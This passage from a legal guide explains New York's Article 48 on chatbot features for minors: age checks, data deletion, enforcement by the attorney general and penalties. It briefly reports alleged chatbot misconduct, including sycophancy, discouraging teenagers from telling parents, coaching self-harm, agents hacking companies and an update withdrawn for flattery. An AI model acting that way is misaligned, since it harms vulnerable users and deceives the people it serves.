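In testing, a method must also detect at least 98% of attempts to cheat it. The caps on wrong passes don't count cases where a method gives no answer, so a method could meet them while failing to classify many people. The draft rules addressed this with a second test, the "total accuracy minimum". *Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) Comments* (Rescorla and Cooper, 2025) explains that under this test, wrong passes and inconclusive results together had to stay within the same caps. At least one of an operator's methods had to meet this test. The final rules still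 include a total accuracy minimum, according to Inside Privacy, the law firm Covington's blog.

The SAFE rules let an operator presume that a user is an adult if every age-check method it offers is inconclusive and it does not otherwise know that the user is a minor. It is unclear whether a chatbot operator could rely on this, because Article 48 requires it to "determine" that the user is not a covered minor, and a presumption made after inconclusive checks is a weak kind of determination.

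An accredited outside body must test and certify each method every year. A company can apparently build its own method and have someone else certify it, although Vielkind reported that platforms must use third-party systems. The Age Check Certification Scheme, a British certifier, published *Implementation of the New York SAFE for Kids Act* (2026) a week before the final text came out. In that notice, it invited platforms to submit in-house systems and said certification would combine an international standard such as ISO/IEC 27566 with New York's own tests.

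The certifier described itself as the only accredited body offering this service. It advised new applicants to apply within 30 days of the rules' publication, and companies it had already certified to apply within 90. It said it could not promise later applicants a certificate in time, though it has a commercial interest in early applications. The state published the rules on July 29, so even the 90 days ended on October 27, the day before Hochul signed Article 48. A chatbot operator that waited for her signature may need to buy a method that someone else has had certified.

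The rules set no limit on how often adults are misclassified as minors. Winecoff argues that this rewards operators for choosing methods that turn adults away. Certifiers must measure this error, and a misclassified adult can appeal. The operator then has ten business days to respond or ask for more information, and must accept at least one kind of evidence other than government ID, according to *Age assurance rules and data handling for social media platforms* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community.

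### Do rules for feeds fit chatbots?

The SAFE rules apply to platforms whose users spend at least 20% of their time on algorithmic feeds. Few chatbots meet that description, but Article 48 adopts only the rules' permitted methods for checking age, not their limit on which platforms are covered. An operator could argue that no method is "permissible under" rules that do not apply to it. A court would probably reject that argument because it would make the second half of the test meaningless.

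Age checks suit chatbots fairly well when users have accounts. *Age Assurance Online* (Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper, 2026) groups AI chatbots with social media as services where the aim is to give minors safer settings rather than shut them out. People tend to use such services for a long time and have often identified themselves already. Users who don't log in are harder to handle, because the operator has no account in which to record the result. They would have to pass a check on each visit or use the restricted version.

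Chatbot operators can also draw on users' conversations, which are an unusually rich source of evidence about age. The rules recognize inference from activity on a platform, which could include systems like OpenAI's age prediction if they pass certification. Rescorla and colleagues warn that behavioural signals cannot establish a user's age at first contact and work better as a backup. Read literally, feature (f) could also stop an operator from using earlier chats to estimate the age of a user who hasn't been checked. A court would have good reason to avoid that result, because section 1801(1) expressly provides for age checks by permitted methods.

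The error caps suit chatbots less well, because the attorney general chose them with feeds and late-night notifications in mind. A 17-year-old mistaken for an adult there sees a more absorbing feed, while the same mistake on a chatbot could expose a teenager to sexual role-play or a simulated romance. The attorney general could use section 1803 to set stricter caps for chatbots.

### Deleting the data and keeping the records

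Under section 1804(2), an operator must delete the information it collects for an age check immediately after the attempt and may not use it for anything else. This duty is separate from the interim standard and continues after January 25. The SAFE rules require operators to keep certain records on users for at least five years. Inside Privacy lists the main ones: that someone attempted a check, which method succeeded, the date, and the user's age status. Operators must also keep monthly totals for each method, and must keep test results and certificates for ten years.

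The conflict is limited because the five-year record doesn't have to include a selfie or a passport scan. Article 48 also has an exception for information a company must keep to comply with "applicable" New York law or regulation. A company such as Meta, which runs both feeds and a chatbot, can use that exception to keep any record the SAFE rules require.

The position is less certain for a company that offers only a chatbot. If Article 48 adopts the SAFE rules' methods but not their record-keeping duties, those duties are not "applicable" to the company, and it cannot rely on the exception. It could still argue that the result of a check is a conclusion it reached, not information it "collected". That argument must be roughly right, because otherwise an operator would have to delete each adult's status at once, check again in every conversation, and have no way to show a court that it had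 checked anyone.

The SAFE rules and Article 48 differ more clearly on what deletion means. The SAFE rules let a company de-identify the data instead of destroying it, as Crowell & Moring's *New York Becomes First State to Restrict Addictive Social Media Features* (2026) notes. Article 48 uses only the word "deleted" and does not define it to include removing the name from a photograph. A chatbot operator should assume it has to destroy the photograph.

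### How accurate are the checks near 18?

Anyone with a camera can use facial age estimation, but it is least reliable for the ages that matter most here. Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance* reports one of the better results from tests by NIST, the US standards agency. Software from the British company Yoti was wrong by an average of 1.71 years for white men aged 18 to 30, and an error of that size could cause a 17-year-old to be classified as an adult.

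Rescorla and Cooper found that even the best algorithms in NIST's tests had a more than 25% chance of estimating a 17-year-old's age as 18 or over, well above New York's cap of 15%. Companies can reduce the error by adding a margin, such as passing only people who appear to be at least 21. In October 2024 the best algorithm in NIST's Challenge 25 category had a false positive rate of about 2.4%, according to Biometric Update's *Age estimation leaders emerge in NIST evaluation*. The category shares its name with the shop practice of asking anyone who looks under 25 for proof of age.

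The margin means that some young adults are not recognized as adults. In an Australian government trial published in 2025, which Rescorla and Cooper cite, Yoti's system failed to recognize 53% of 18-year-olds, 50% of 19-year-olds, 32% of 20-year-olds and 11% of 21-year-olds as adults. It made no such mistakes from age 22. Other methods also fail for some young adults. By Verifymy's own figures, its email check missed between 11% and 25% of people aged 18 to 29, depending on age and sex. A 2020 survey suggests that about 15% of Americans aged 18 and 19 have no valid government photo ID.

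Age estimation technology is improving. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in 2026 that one company's algorithm had cut its false negative rate, the share of people it wrongly judged too young, to 6.0% for women and 12.8% for men. Both rates were among the lowest NIST had recorded, but the error was still about twice as common for men. During the rulemaking, the NYC Health Department (2025) supported caps that vary by age, but worried that the rate at which minors pass as adults could also differ widely by sex, ethnicity and image quality. The caps in the final rules vary only by age.

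Offering several methods helps adults prove their age. If the failures were independent, only about 8% of 18-year-olds would both fail Yoti's face scan and lack an ID. But a second method also gives minors another chance to pass as adults. Suppose an operator offers two methods that each wrongly pass 15% of 17-year-olds, the most the rules allow. If every 17-year-old tried both and the errors were independent, about 28% would pass at least one. Each method would still be within its cap, and under the two-part test the operator could lawfully give those teenagers the adult version until it learned their age.

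### The privacy objection

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, has opposed New York's age checks since the attorney general began work on the SAFE rules. Its comments argued that protecting children online should not require sweeping surveillance and censorship (summarized in Tsukayama, 2024, *EFF to New York*). The trade group NetChoice also objects that screening out minors requires every user to hand over sensitive information, and that storing this information attracts thieves.

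EFF has more specific objections to the final rules, according to the anoni.net digest. It fears that companies could use de-identified data to train AI models, or that someone could re-identify the people in it after a breach. It also thinks the five-year record could be misused. Because platforms must take reasonable steps to detect users who hide their location, EFF expects more location tracking, which may affect people who use virtual private networks (VPNs) for ordinary privacy.

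New York limits how companies may check users' ages. A company may collect only the minimum data it needs, may not use it for another purpose, and must delete or de-identify it immediately. It must also explain its methods to users, and any outside verification firm must follow the same rules. Common Sense Media (2026) welcomed the final rules and praised the requirement to minimize data collection and retention.

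These limits answer part of the objection. Article 48 itself bans other uses of age-check data, so a chatbot operator may not train a model on the selfies it collects. This addresses EFF's first fear better than the SAFE rules do. But Rescorla and Cooper point out that a deletion rule protects people only if companies obey it, and users cannot see whether they have. They cite the messaging company Discord, which admitted in October 2025 that hackers may have obtained ID photos of 70,000 users.

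The risk may be greater for chatbots than for feeds, because people confide in them about their health and relationships. Rescorla and colleagues note that no technical barrier stops an age-check company and the service it works for from combining a user's identity with their activity. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique that lets a phone prove its owner is over 18 without revealing anything else, would create such a barrier. Rescorla and Cooper wanted New York to require these proofs once the main phone operating systems supported them, but the final rules only permit them.

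For now, the most private option for adults is to skip the age check and use a restricted version of the chatbot, but Article 48 does not require operators to offer them one. A state law that makes adults choose between a restricted chatbot and proving their age also raises a First Amendment question.

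## How does a complaint become a case?

Anyone can report a chatbot to the attorney general, but only the attorney general can bring a case under Article 48. The law does not require the office to investigate or answer a complaint. If the office takes up a complaint, it can demand the company's records, negotiate a settlement or sue.

### Where to complain

Section 1802(2) requires the attorney general to "maintain a website to receive complaints, information or referrals" from the public about whether a company is complying. The New York State Senate's text leaves the site's design to the office and does not list questions the form must include or set a deadline for replies. The duty starts when the act takes effect, and no dedicated site had been found by December 6, 2026.

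"Information or referrals" covers more than complaints from families. A teacher could report what a tutoring bot said to a class, and an engineer could report the results of a company's own tests. James's office has already encouraged industry workers to report unsafe practices through its whistleblower process, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* (2026).

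Until the site opens, New Yorkers can use the attorney general's ordinary consumer complaint service. JusticeDirect's *New York Attorney General complaint*, an undated and unofficial guide, lists the phone number as 1-800-771-7755 and describes an online form that requires very little information. Knowingly filing a false complaint can be a misdemeanor.

The guide also describes a free, informal mediation program, closed to anyone who has a lawyer or has already gone to court. Mediation may recover a subscription fee but is a poor way to change how a chatbot talks to children. It also involves contact with the company, so parents may want to consider how much of a child's conversation to share.

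A complaint filed before Article 48 takes effect cannot allege a violation of that article. It can still describe a deceptive claim about safety or a breach of Article 47, such as a companion app that failed to respond to talk of suicide.

### What evidence would help

Article 48 does not say what a complaint must contain, but its definitions show which facts an investigator will need:

- **The whole exchange.** A screenshot of one reply is less useful than an export of the conversation, because some features, such as unprompted emotional questions, depend on what the user typed first.
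- **Dates and times.** A complaint about a chatbot's use of old personal information needs two dates: when the child supplied the information and when the chatbot used it.
- **The user's age and any age check.** The age stated on the account matters, as does anything the child typed that revealed it. So does a note of whether the company ever asked for proof.
- **The user's location.** The law applies only if the user was physically in New York.
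- **The product and its settings.** The same company may run a teenage version and an adult version, with memory on or off.

Evidence that the chatbot has done the same thing more than once also helps, because a court may decide that a single reply is not a "design feature". Parents should not ask a child to repeat a dangerous conversation to get this evidence, since investigators can open test accounts.

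Copying or forwarding sexual images of a child can itself be a crime, so a parent should report them to the police or to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, which runs a national tip line, and ask how to preserve the evidence.

### How the office can investigate

Under section 1802(1), the attorney general may act "upon complaint or otherwise", so a case can also begin with a news story, a watchdog's tests or the office's own test accounts. These may be more common starting points than complaints, because a parent usually has only one child's conversations, while an organization such as Common Sense Media can run the same prompts through dozens of accounts.

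Article 48 does not itself give the attorney general subpoena power, so the office would probably rely on section 63(12) of New York's Executive Law, which it has used for decades against businesses that break the law repeatedly. That section lets the attorney general take testimony and issue subpoenas before filing a case. It applies to "repeated" illegal acts, which it defines to include conduct that affects more than one person. A flaw in a chatbot with many young users should meet that test easily, though one odd reply to one child might not.

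The most valuable documents would be ones parents can't obtain, such as the written instructions a company gives its chatbot, its tests for sycophancy, its records of age checks, and any internal messages in which staff discussed a problem and did not fix it. A company can ask a court to cancel or narrow a subpoena. If it refuses to comply, the office has to ask a court to compel it.

In such a dispute, the office generally has to show that it has the authority and some factual basis to investigate, and that the documents are relevant. Complaints can supply the factual basis, so fifty similar complaints about one app may matter even if the office never takes up any of them individually.

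### Notice, settlement and suit

Article 48 does not require the attorney general to warn a company before suing. It also has no cure period, which is a set time for a company to fix a violation and avoid liability. An operator that removes an unsafe feature the day after a subpoena arrives is still liable for violations that occurred before the removal.

Other laws may add a short notice period. If the attorney general also sues under section 349 of the General Business Law, New York's general ban on deceptive business practices, the office must normally notify the company by certified mail and give it five business days to explain in writing why it should not be sued. An application under section 63(12) requires five days' notice to the defendant. Neither period gives the company a right to avoid the case by fixing the violation.

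Many investigations end without a lawsuit. Section 63(15) of the Executive Law lets the attorney general accept an "assurance of discontinuance", a written promise to stop the conduct, instead of suing. These agreements often include payments and business changes, and do not need a judge's approval. If the company later breaks the promise, proof of the breach counts as proof of the original violation unless the company can rebut it. A chatbot company might well prefer such an agreement to a public trial over its internal tests. The office might prefer it too, since a settlement can define "flattery" in practical terms without the risk of a court defining it narrowly.

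If talks fail, section 1802(1) allows the attorney general to bring either an action or a special proceeding. An action is an ordinary lawsuit, in which the two sides exchange evidence and may go to trial. A special proceeding is faster because the attorney general files a petition with sworn statements and exhibits, and the judge can decide on those papers unless an important fact is in dispute. It would suit a case against a company that ran no age checks at all and does not deny it. A dispute over whether a model tends to flatter teenagers would probably require expert witnesses, and therefore an action.

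In either kind of case, the attorney general sues on behalf of the people of New York. The parent who complained is not a party and cannot veto a settlement, though the office may ask them to testify. Whether a family can bring its own case is a separate matter.

Article 48 sets no deadline for suing. Under the state's general rules, the attorney general usually has three years to sue over a liability created by a statute and six years to bring a claim under section 63(12).

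### Suing before any harm, and suing companies elsewhere

The attorney general can act before a violation occurs, because section 1802(1) also covers a person who "is about to engage in" unlawful conduct. If a company announced that next week it would give every user in New York a chatbot that plays a devoted girlfriend, with no age check, the office could ask a court to block the launch. It would need evidence of a definite plan, such as an announcement or a test release, because a feature that a company is still discussing is hard to describe as imminent. The office can use this power only once section 1802 is in force, so it cannot use it in December to block a launch planned for January.

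The same sentence covers people "within or outside the state", which matters because few of the largest chatbot companies are based in New York (OpenAI, for instance, is in San Francisco). Whether a New York court has power over a particular defendant also depends on the company's dealings with the state. A company with thousands of paying subscribers in New York would struggle to argue that the court lacks that power. A small foreign app with a few free users there has a better argument, and even if it lost, collecting money from it could be difficult.

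### Who will handle the cases, and from when?

On November 17, 2026, James announced a new team, the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement and Transparency Unit (ASSET). Cristy Phillips, formerly special counsel in the office's Economic Justice Division, leads it. According to StateScoop's *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement* (2026), ASSET will help enforce laws including the restrictions on harmful chatbot features for children and the duty to respond to suicidal users.

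Besides chatbots, ASSET will lead enforcement of the RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, and deal with digital scams, data security and intimate images made with AI. It will also write policy proposals and give technical help to other parts of the office. The unit is part of the Economic Justice Division and works with the existing Bureau of Internet and Technology. Fingerlakes1.com reported that the office was still building the team. Neither report gives the unit's budget or staff size, and Article 48 provides no money.

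New Yorkers voted for attorney general on November 3, for a term that begins on January 1, 2027. The two reports on ASSET do not give the result, but James will probably still be in office. The reports treat her as the person who will run the unit, and an outgoing attorney general would have little reason to recruit for one.

The announcement also bears on the disputed starting date. *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats* described the chatbot law as "scheduled to take effect in June 2027", in a sentence about the laws James said her office could use. If that date came from the announcement, the office that will bring the cases expects a June start, which would be much better evidence of an agreed delay than the unnamed report Bot Mutiny mentioned. But the article does not quote the office on the date, and StateScoop's account of the same announcement gives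 no date for the chatbot law.

Even if the law applies from January 1, an attorney general who expects a June start is unlikely to sue over a chatbot's flattering reply in February, but operators cannot use that restraint as a legal defence. Parents still have reason to save evidence from those months, partly because it could support a claim under Article 47 or section 349.

### Rules that could settle the unclear points

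Section 1803 lets the attorney general make rules "as necessary to effectuate and enforce" Article 48. The rules could define when a chatbot session ends, give examples of praise that is not flattery, or confirm that a safety system may look at earlier conversations. They could not remove a feature from the list, because a rule cannot repeal part of a statute.

The attorney general can add to the list through feature (h), which covers any other design feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors "as identified via regulations". Until the office identifies one in a rule, (h) prohibits nothing, and only the other eleven prohibitions apply. The office might use (h) against a chatbot that notifies a lonely teenager that it has been waiting for them. It could not use (h) to restore the ban on encouraging violence against others that lawmakers removed, because such encouragement need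 not involve companionship or deception.

Under New York's State Administrative Procedure Act, the office must publish a proposed rule in the *State Register*, a weekly state publication, with an analysis of its likely effects. The public then has at least 60 days to comment. If the office makes substantial changes, it must publish a revised version and allow another 45 days for comment. When it adopts the rule, it must publish its assessment of the comments.

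As of December 6, 2026, there was no known proposed rule for Article 48. Even if the office published one in the next issue, on December 9, the comment period would run into February. An emergency rule could take effect as soon as the office filed it, but the office would have to find an urgent public need, and the rule would last no more than 90 days at first. The office's timing on the SAFE rules suggests a slower pace, since it published the final rules in July 2026 under an act passed in 2024.

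The office can also publish informal guidance without going through these steps. Companies would learn from it what the attorney general intends to pursue, but courts would not have to follow it.

### What has happened under Article 47

The closest guide to how the office may enforce the new law is Article 47, which it has been able to enforce since November 5, 2025. That month, Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of their duties, and James said she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products, according to WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025).

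Thirteen months later, no case or settlement under Article 47 has come to light. The office may have investigations under way, since it does not usually announce them. Manatt's *New York’s Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect* notes that private individuals cannot sue under the law, so only the attorney general could have brought a case. No judge appears to have interpreted the definition of an AI companion that Article 48 borrows.

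James has been more active alongside other states. On December 10, 2025, she and 41 other attorneys general wrote to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025). They asked the companies to give clear warnings about harmful or delusional replies and to notify users who had been exposed to dangerous content. They also warned that some replies might already break state laws against encouraging crime, promoting drug use or giving mental health advice without a license, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *States push big tech to fix dangerous AI chatbot risks* (2025).

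In October 2026, James joined a coalition of 40 attorneys general in asking for protections in any sale of Character Technologies, the bankrupt company behind Character.AI. The states were concerned that a buyer could acquire millions of sensitive conversations and voice recordings (Fingerlakes1.com, *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*, 2026). Character.AI had restricted minors' access to some features, but the states argued that the restrictions were voluntary and incomplete, and that a new owner could reverse them (Illinois Attorney General, *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy*, 2026).

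Enforcement can be slow. Several states began investigating Character.AI after a family filed a wrongful death lawsuit in 2024. By October 2026, the company was bankrupt and the Illinois office was still calling the states' findings "potential" violations.

### The eight states' suits against OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the same day as the bankruptcy filing, eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. New York did not join them, and the reports give no reason. Judging by the Connecticut Attorney General's list of signatories, five of the eight had signed the December 2025 warning letter with James ten months earlier.

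The states rely on general consumer protection laws rather than laws written for chatbots. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it more, and that it then harmed some of them. They also allege that the company misled the public about ChatGPT's safety and did not adequately disclose known risks. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and award civil penalties and damages.

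Arizona's complaint alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling parents, friends or the authorities. Other claims concern dangerous medical advice, help with planning mass shootings, and AI agents that hacked other companies. Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026) reports that Idaho's complaint refers to "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse". No court has yet tested these allegations.

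Most of Article 48's prohibitions require no proof of deception or harm, so it would make some of these claims easier to prove in New York, at least for minors and users whose age has not been checked, though it would not cover every claim.

| Allegation by the states | Position under Article 48 |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT is overly agreeable | Probably covered, as flattery or sycophancy (d) |
| It simulates compassion | Covered if its replies suggest human emotions (a) |
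| It discourages teenagers from telling parents | Probably covered, as encouraging secrecy or avoidance of suitable adults (j) |
| It coaches people to kill themselves | Covered (i) |
| It helps people plan attacks on others | Not covered |
| It gives dangerous medical advice | Covered only in some cases, such as advice that facilitates disordered eating (i) |
| OpenAI misled the public about safety | Not covered; a claim for section 349 |

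A New York complaint against a large company would therefore probably include claims under both Article 48 and section 349. The section 349 claims would cover conduct that Article 48 does not, and they would remain if a court struck down part of the newer law.

OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and that no system can be perfect, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), which Newsroom America credits to the technology newsletter Platformer. The company said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". Its argument about protections may help in a consumer protection case, where a company's precautions bear on whether its conduct was unfair or its claims misleading. It would help less under Article 48, which has no defence for reasonable care, although strong precautions could persuade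 the attorney general to settle.

The suits follow a method that has worked against Meta. Attorneys general from 42 states and territories took part in litigation against the company in 2023, and about three years later, in August 2026, it agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state. The group suing OpenAI is far smaller, and all its attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans.

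OpenAI may also argue that the evidence is out of date. Fortune notes that every incident in the complaints may predate August 2026, when OpenAI introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers. The states answer that it is far from clear that this version is safer, and Common Sense Media said in October that some of its protections do not work as intended. The attorney general will need new evidence under Article 48 regardless, because the law does not apply to replies a chatbot gave before it took effect.

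## What damages, penalties and orders can a court impose?

Section 1802(1) of Article 48 lets the attorney general ask a court for any combination of refunds, damages, civil penalties, the surrender of gains and an order to stop the violations. A judge does not have to grant all of them. The same conduct could carry a maximum penalty of $25,000 or $75 million, depending on how the court counts violations, which the law does not define.

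### Orders to stop

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, and a company that ignores one risks further punishment for contempt of court. Injunctions do the most for children still using the product. A judge could tell an operator to remove a girlfriend persona, start checking ages or let an outside expert test its chatbot. Levy lists shutting down the chatbot among the possible penalties. The law's text does not mention a shutdown, but a judge could order one by injunction, most plausibly against a companion app that has little to offer without its unsafe features.

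The law also allows "preliminary relief", an order that applies while the case is going on. This could matter more than the final judgment, because an operator may replace its model several times before a trial. The judge usually considers whether the state is likely to win and which side would suffer more from a wrong decision. These factors favour the state if a chatbot is encouraging teenagers to harm themselves, but it is much less clear that they do if the chatbot is flattering them.

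A case over Prevagen, a supplement advertised as a memory aid, suggests that a judge may read an injunction narrowly. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, and New York's attorney general sued Prevagen's makers in 2017, and in 2024 a federal judge barred eight advertising claims. The attorney general later asked the judge to enforce that order against a new slogan. The judge refused in January 2026, ruling that the office could not "shoehorn an entirely new set of facts into an existing Judgment", according to the law firm Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance* (2026).

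An order that bars one chatbot persona from declaring love might not cover the next persona, and chatbot companies change their models far more often than supplement makers change their slogans. But a broad order to stop flattering minors would be as vague as the law itself. The maker of Prevagen, a supplement, is already arguing on appeal that a ban on "similar" claims is too vague.

### Refunds, gains and damages

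Restitution returns the money or property that an operator obtained through a violation. For chatbots, that mostly means subscription fees. A family that paid $20 a month for a year could recover up to $240, while a child who used the free version would have nothing to recover.

An operator would probably argue that its subscribers got a useful chatbot along with the unlawful features. In *People v Image Plastic Surgery, LLC* (2022), a New York appeals court, the Appellate Division, First Department, rejected a similar argument from a clinic that had advertised an unapproved stem cell procedure. It upheld $1,193,150 in restitution. Some patients might have felt better, but the court considered that benefit trivial compared with what the clinic had advertised. The operator's argument would be stronger than the clinic's, because a subscriber who used a chatbot for a year of chemistry homework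 benefited more than those patients did.

The attorney general could estimate the restitution owed to families without collecting a receipt from each one. In *People v. Orbital Publishing Group, Inc* (FindLaw), a 2021 case about a scheme that took tens of millions of dollars from consumers, the same court accepted restitution based on reasonable "calculations and extrapolations".

Disgorgement takes away what the operator gained, regardless of what its customers lost. This makes it more useful than restitution against operators of free chatbots, who may earn money from advertising or use conversations to improve their models. Because the law covers "profits or gains", a company that loses money overall could still have something to give up. But the office would need evidence of the amount. The Prevagen judge found nothing to support disgorgement claims that the parties had only "occasionally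 discussed".

The law allows compensation for damages "caused directly or indirectly" by a violation and sets no cap. This could cover a teenager's therapy or hospital bills, and perhaps public costs such as extra school counselling. "Indirectly" widens the range of losses, but the attorney general would still have to prove that the violation caused them. If a teenager was depressed before using a chatbot, expert witnesses are likely to disagree about how much harm the chatbot did. Penalties do not require this proof, so the attorney general may prefer them when harm is hard to trace.

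In its May memo, The Business Council objected that disgorgement, together with private lawsuits and punitive damages, would create "unquantifiable litigation risk". The enacted text keeps disgorgement but does not provide for private lawsuits or punitive damages.

### Would an injured child receive any money?

The attorney general sues "in the name and on behalf of the people of the state", so any damages go first to the state, not the child. Article 48 does not require the attorney general to seek damages for a particular child or to pass them on.

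Section 4 of the State Finance Law (New York State Senate, *Payments, transfers and deposits*, 2024) normally requires money from a judgment or settlement to go into the state treasury, and no agency can spend it until the legislature appropriates it. The section exempts damages or restitution paid solely to people whom the defendant "specifically injured or harmed". The judgment or settlement must name those people or describe them well enough to identify them. The reference site LegalFix reproduces a parallel rule in the Executive Law for money that the attorney general recovers.

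An injured child could therefore receive compensation, but only if the office asks for it and the judgment provides for it. For example, a judgment could set aside $2 million for New York users under 18 whom a chatbot had encouraged to harm themselves, with the company's records used to identify them. The office could then pay them without waiting for the legislature. If the company instead settles by paying a lump sum to the state, the child's family may get nothing directly.

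New York's recent settlements over products used by teenagers have mainly funded public programs. The state's $112.7 million from the e-cigarette company JUUL went to counties, regional education boards and the five largest cities to combat underage vaping, according to Legal Newsline. When Meta settled in August, James (2026) said New York would receive up to $1.15 billion and called the money "significant new resources for our communities". Prevention programs may help more children than individual payments would, but they do not cover an injured child's medical bills.

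Civil penalties are punishment, so an injured child has no claim to them. Article 47 directs its penalties to a suicide prevention fund. Article 48 names no fund, so its penalties would go to the treasury for the legislature to spend as it chose, even in a case where a chatbot had encouraged suicide.

### How many violations are there?

The enacted text sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 per violation, as does an earlier version of the bill published by the New York State Senate. Neither text defines what counts as one violation. A May fact sheet from Common Sense Media instead gives the maximum as $5,000 per violation.

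Suppose 1,000 minors in New York each receive three prohibited replies from the same chatbot. The maximum depends on what the court counts:

| One violation is... | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| each design feature, if one feature produced all the replies | 1 | $25,000 |
| each design feature, if three features produced them | 3 | $75,000 |
| each child | 1,000 | $25 million |
| each reply | 3,000 | $75 million |

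Counting one violation per child fits the law's wording best. In the text published by the New York State Senate, the unlawful act is to provide unsafe features "to a covered user", and the definition of those features begins with "one or more". A company that gave three unsafe features to each of 1,000 children would therefore seem to have committed 1,000 violations rather than 3,000.

The attorney general could argue for counting each reply as a violation, because most items on the list describe outputs. An operator would probably argue that one design decision is one violation. A company with a million young users would then face the same maximum penalty as a company with ten, which would make the penalty almost meaningless for large operators.

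If courts count violations by user, age checks matter more than the number of bad replies, because adults whose ages the operator didn't check count too. An operator that provided a girlfriend persona to 100,000 New Yorkers without checking their ages would face a maximum of $2.5 billion, even if most of them were adults.

### What judges have ordered in similar cases

New York judges have wide discretion over penalties, and they often order much less than the maximum. In the stem cell case, the trial judge imposed $2,500 for each day the clinic's website was up, which came to $2,962,500 for a little over three years. The appeals court cut this to $285,000 because it thought the penalty was "more properly connected to the number of consumers affected". The new figure works out to $2,500 each for 114 consumers.

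The appeals court used its own discretion to choose a different amount. The law professor Tushnet (2022) notes that it did not suggest the trial judge had abused his discretion by counting days. The ruling supports counting children under Article 48, but the court limited its reasoning to the circumstances of that case. The clinic's daily rate was half the $5,000 maximum in the state's consumer protection law (New York State Senate, *Civil penalty*, 2023). Half of Article 48's maximum for each of the 1,000 children would be $12.5 million.

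A judge can also find violations and impose no penalty. The jury in the Prevagen case found that all eight claims lacked scientific support, but only two were materially misleading. The judge banned all eight and refused penalties, citing the jury's findings on the other six and evidence that the defendants had intended no harm. The attorney general appealed, and a federal appeals court heard arguments on February 26, 2026, according to Mintz's *Cognitive Dissonance II* (2026). No ruling on the appeal has been found.

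Article 48 also lets the judge set the amount, so an operator's testing and quick repairs could reduce the penalty but would not excuse the violation.

The Constitution's ban on excessive fines limits how much a court can impose. In the 2021 *Orbital* case, the First Department held the penalties constitutional because they were well within the statutory limits, and found that the whole judgment was not "grossly disproportional" to the offence. That reasoning would help the attorney general defend a large total. But in August 2025 the same court threw out a disgorgement order of about half a billion dollars, including interest, against Donald Trump and his business as an excessive fine. The attorney general appealed.

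The state would struggle to defend a $2.5 billion penalty for flattery if there were no evidence that anyone was hurt. It would have a much better argument if a company knew its chatbot was encouraging suicide and left it running.

### Destroying data and algorithms

A court that orders disgorgement under Article 48 can also make an operator destroy data it obtained unlawfully, along with "any algorithm trained in such data". The word "in" presumably means "on". Yanes reports that the state, in its announcement, described this as destroying AI models. For a company whose main asset is its model, destroying it could be the most severe remedy in the law.

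It is less clear which data would qualify, because Article 48 bans unsafe chatbot features and does not generally regulate data collection. The best candidate is information that a child revealed in response to an unsafe feature. For example, if a chatbot asks a 13-year-old, unprompted, whether she feels loved, and the company trains a model on her answer, the company has obtained that answer through a violation.

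The express power to destroy algorithms applies only to data that the operator obtained unlawfully. Selfies that an operator keeps after an age check fit that wording less well, because the operator obtained them lawfully, even though keeping them violates section 1804(2). The same problem arises with health details that a child volunteers and a chatbot unlawfully uses the next day. A judge could still order the operator to delete this information as part of an injunction.

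The FTC has used similar orders since 2019, when it told the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to destroy data taken from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from it. In 2021 it required Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, to delete facial recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 the company formerly known as Weight Watchers agreed to destroy algorithms derived from data that its weight-loss app had collected from children without parental consent. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid accepted a similar order in 2023 over facial recognition in its shops.

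These orders show that the remedy is practical for small, specialized systems. They are weaker precedents for large language models because none of them involved one. Everalbum, Weight Watchers and Rite Aid also settled, so no judge had to decide in a contested case whether destroying their algorithms was proportionate.

Training a language model makes many small adjustments to billions of numerical values as the model processes text. What the model learns from one child's conversations is spread across those values, so deleting the chat logs does not remove it. "Unlearning" methods are meant to reduce the influence of particular data, but it is hard to prove that they have removed all of it. The only certain way to remove that influence is to retrain the model without the data, which can be extremely expensive for a leading model.

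An operator may not have to retrain the model from the beginning. Companies often use conversations in the later stages of training, so the operator could return to a version saved before it added the children's data and repeat only those stages. The attorney general would need detailed training records to identify that version.

Read literally, the phrase "any algorithm" would let a court order the destruction of an entire model because of one unlawfully obtained conversation among trillions of words. A judge is unlikely to go that far, especially since people outside New York would lose the model too. The Prevagen appeal may offer some guidance, because Prevagen's maker argues that a New York statute cannot support a nationwide injunction.

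A more likely order would require the company to delete the conversations, keep them out of future training and destroy smaller models built mainly from them, possibly including one that predicts which replies users will like. Such an order might also address the cause of the violation. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update within days because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, and partly blamed training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

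### Contract terms and company structures

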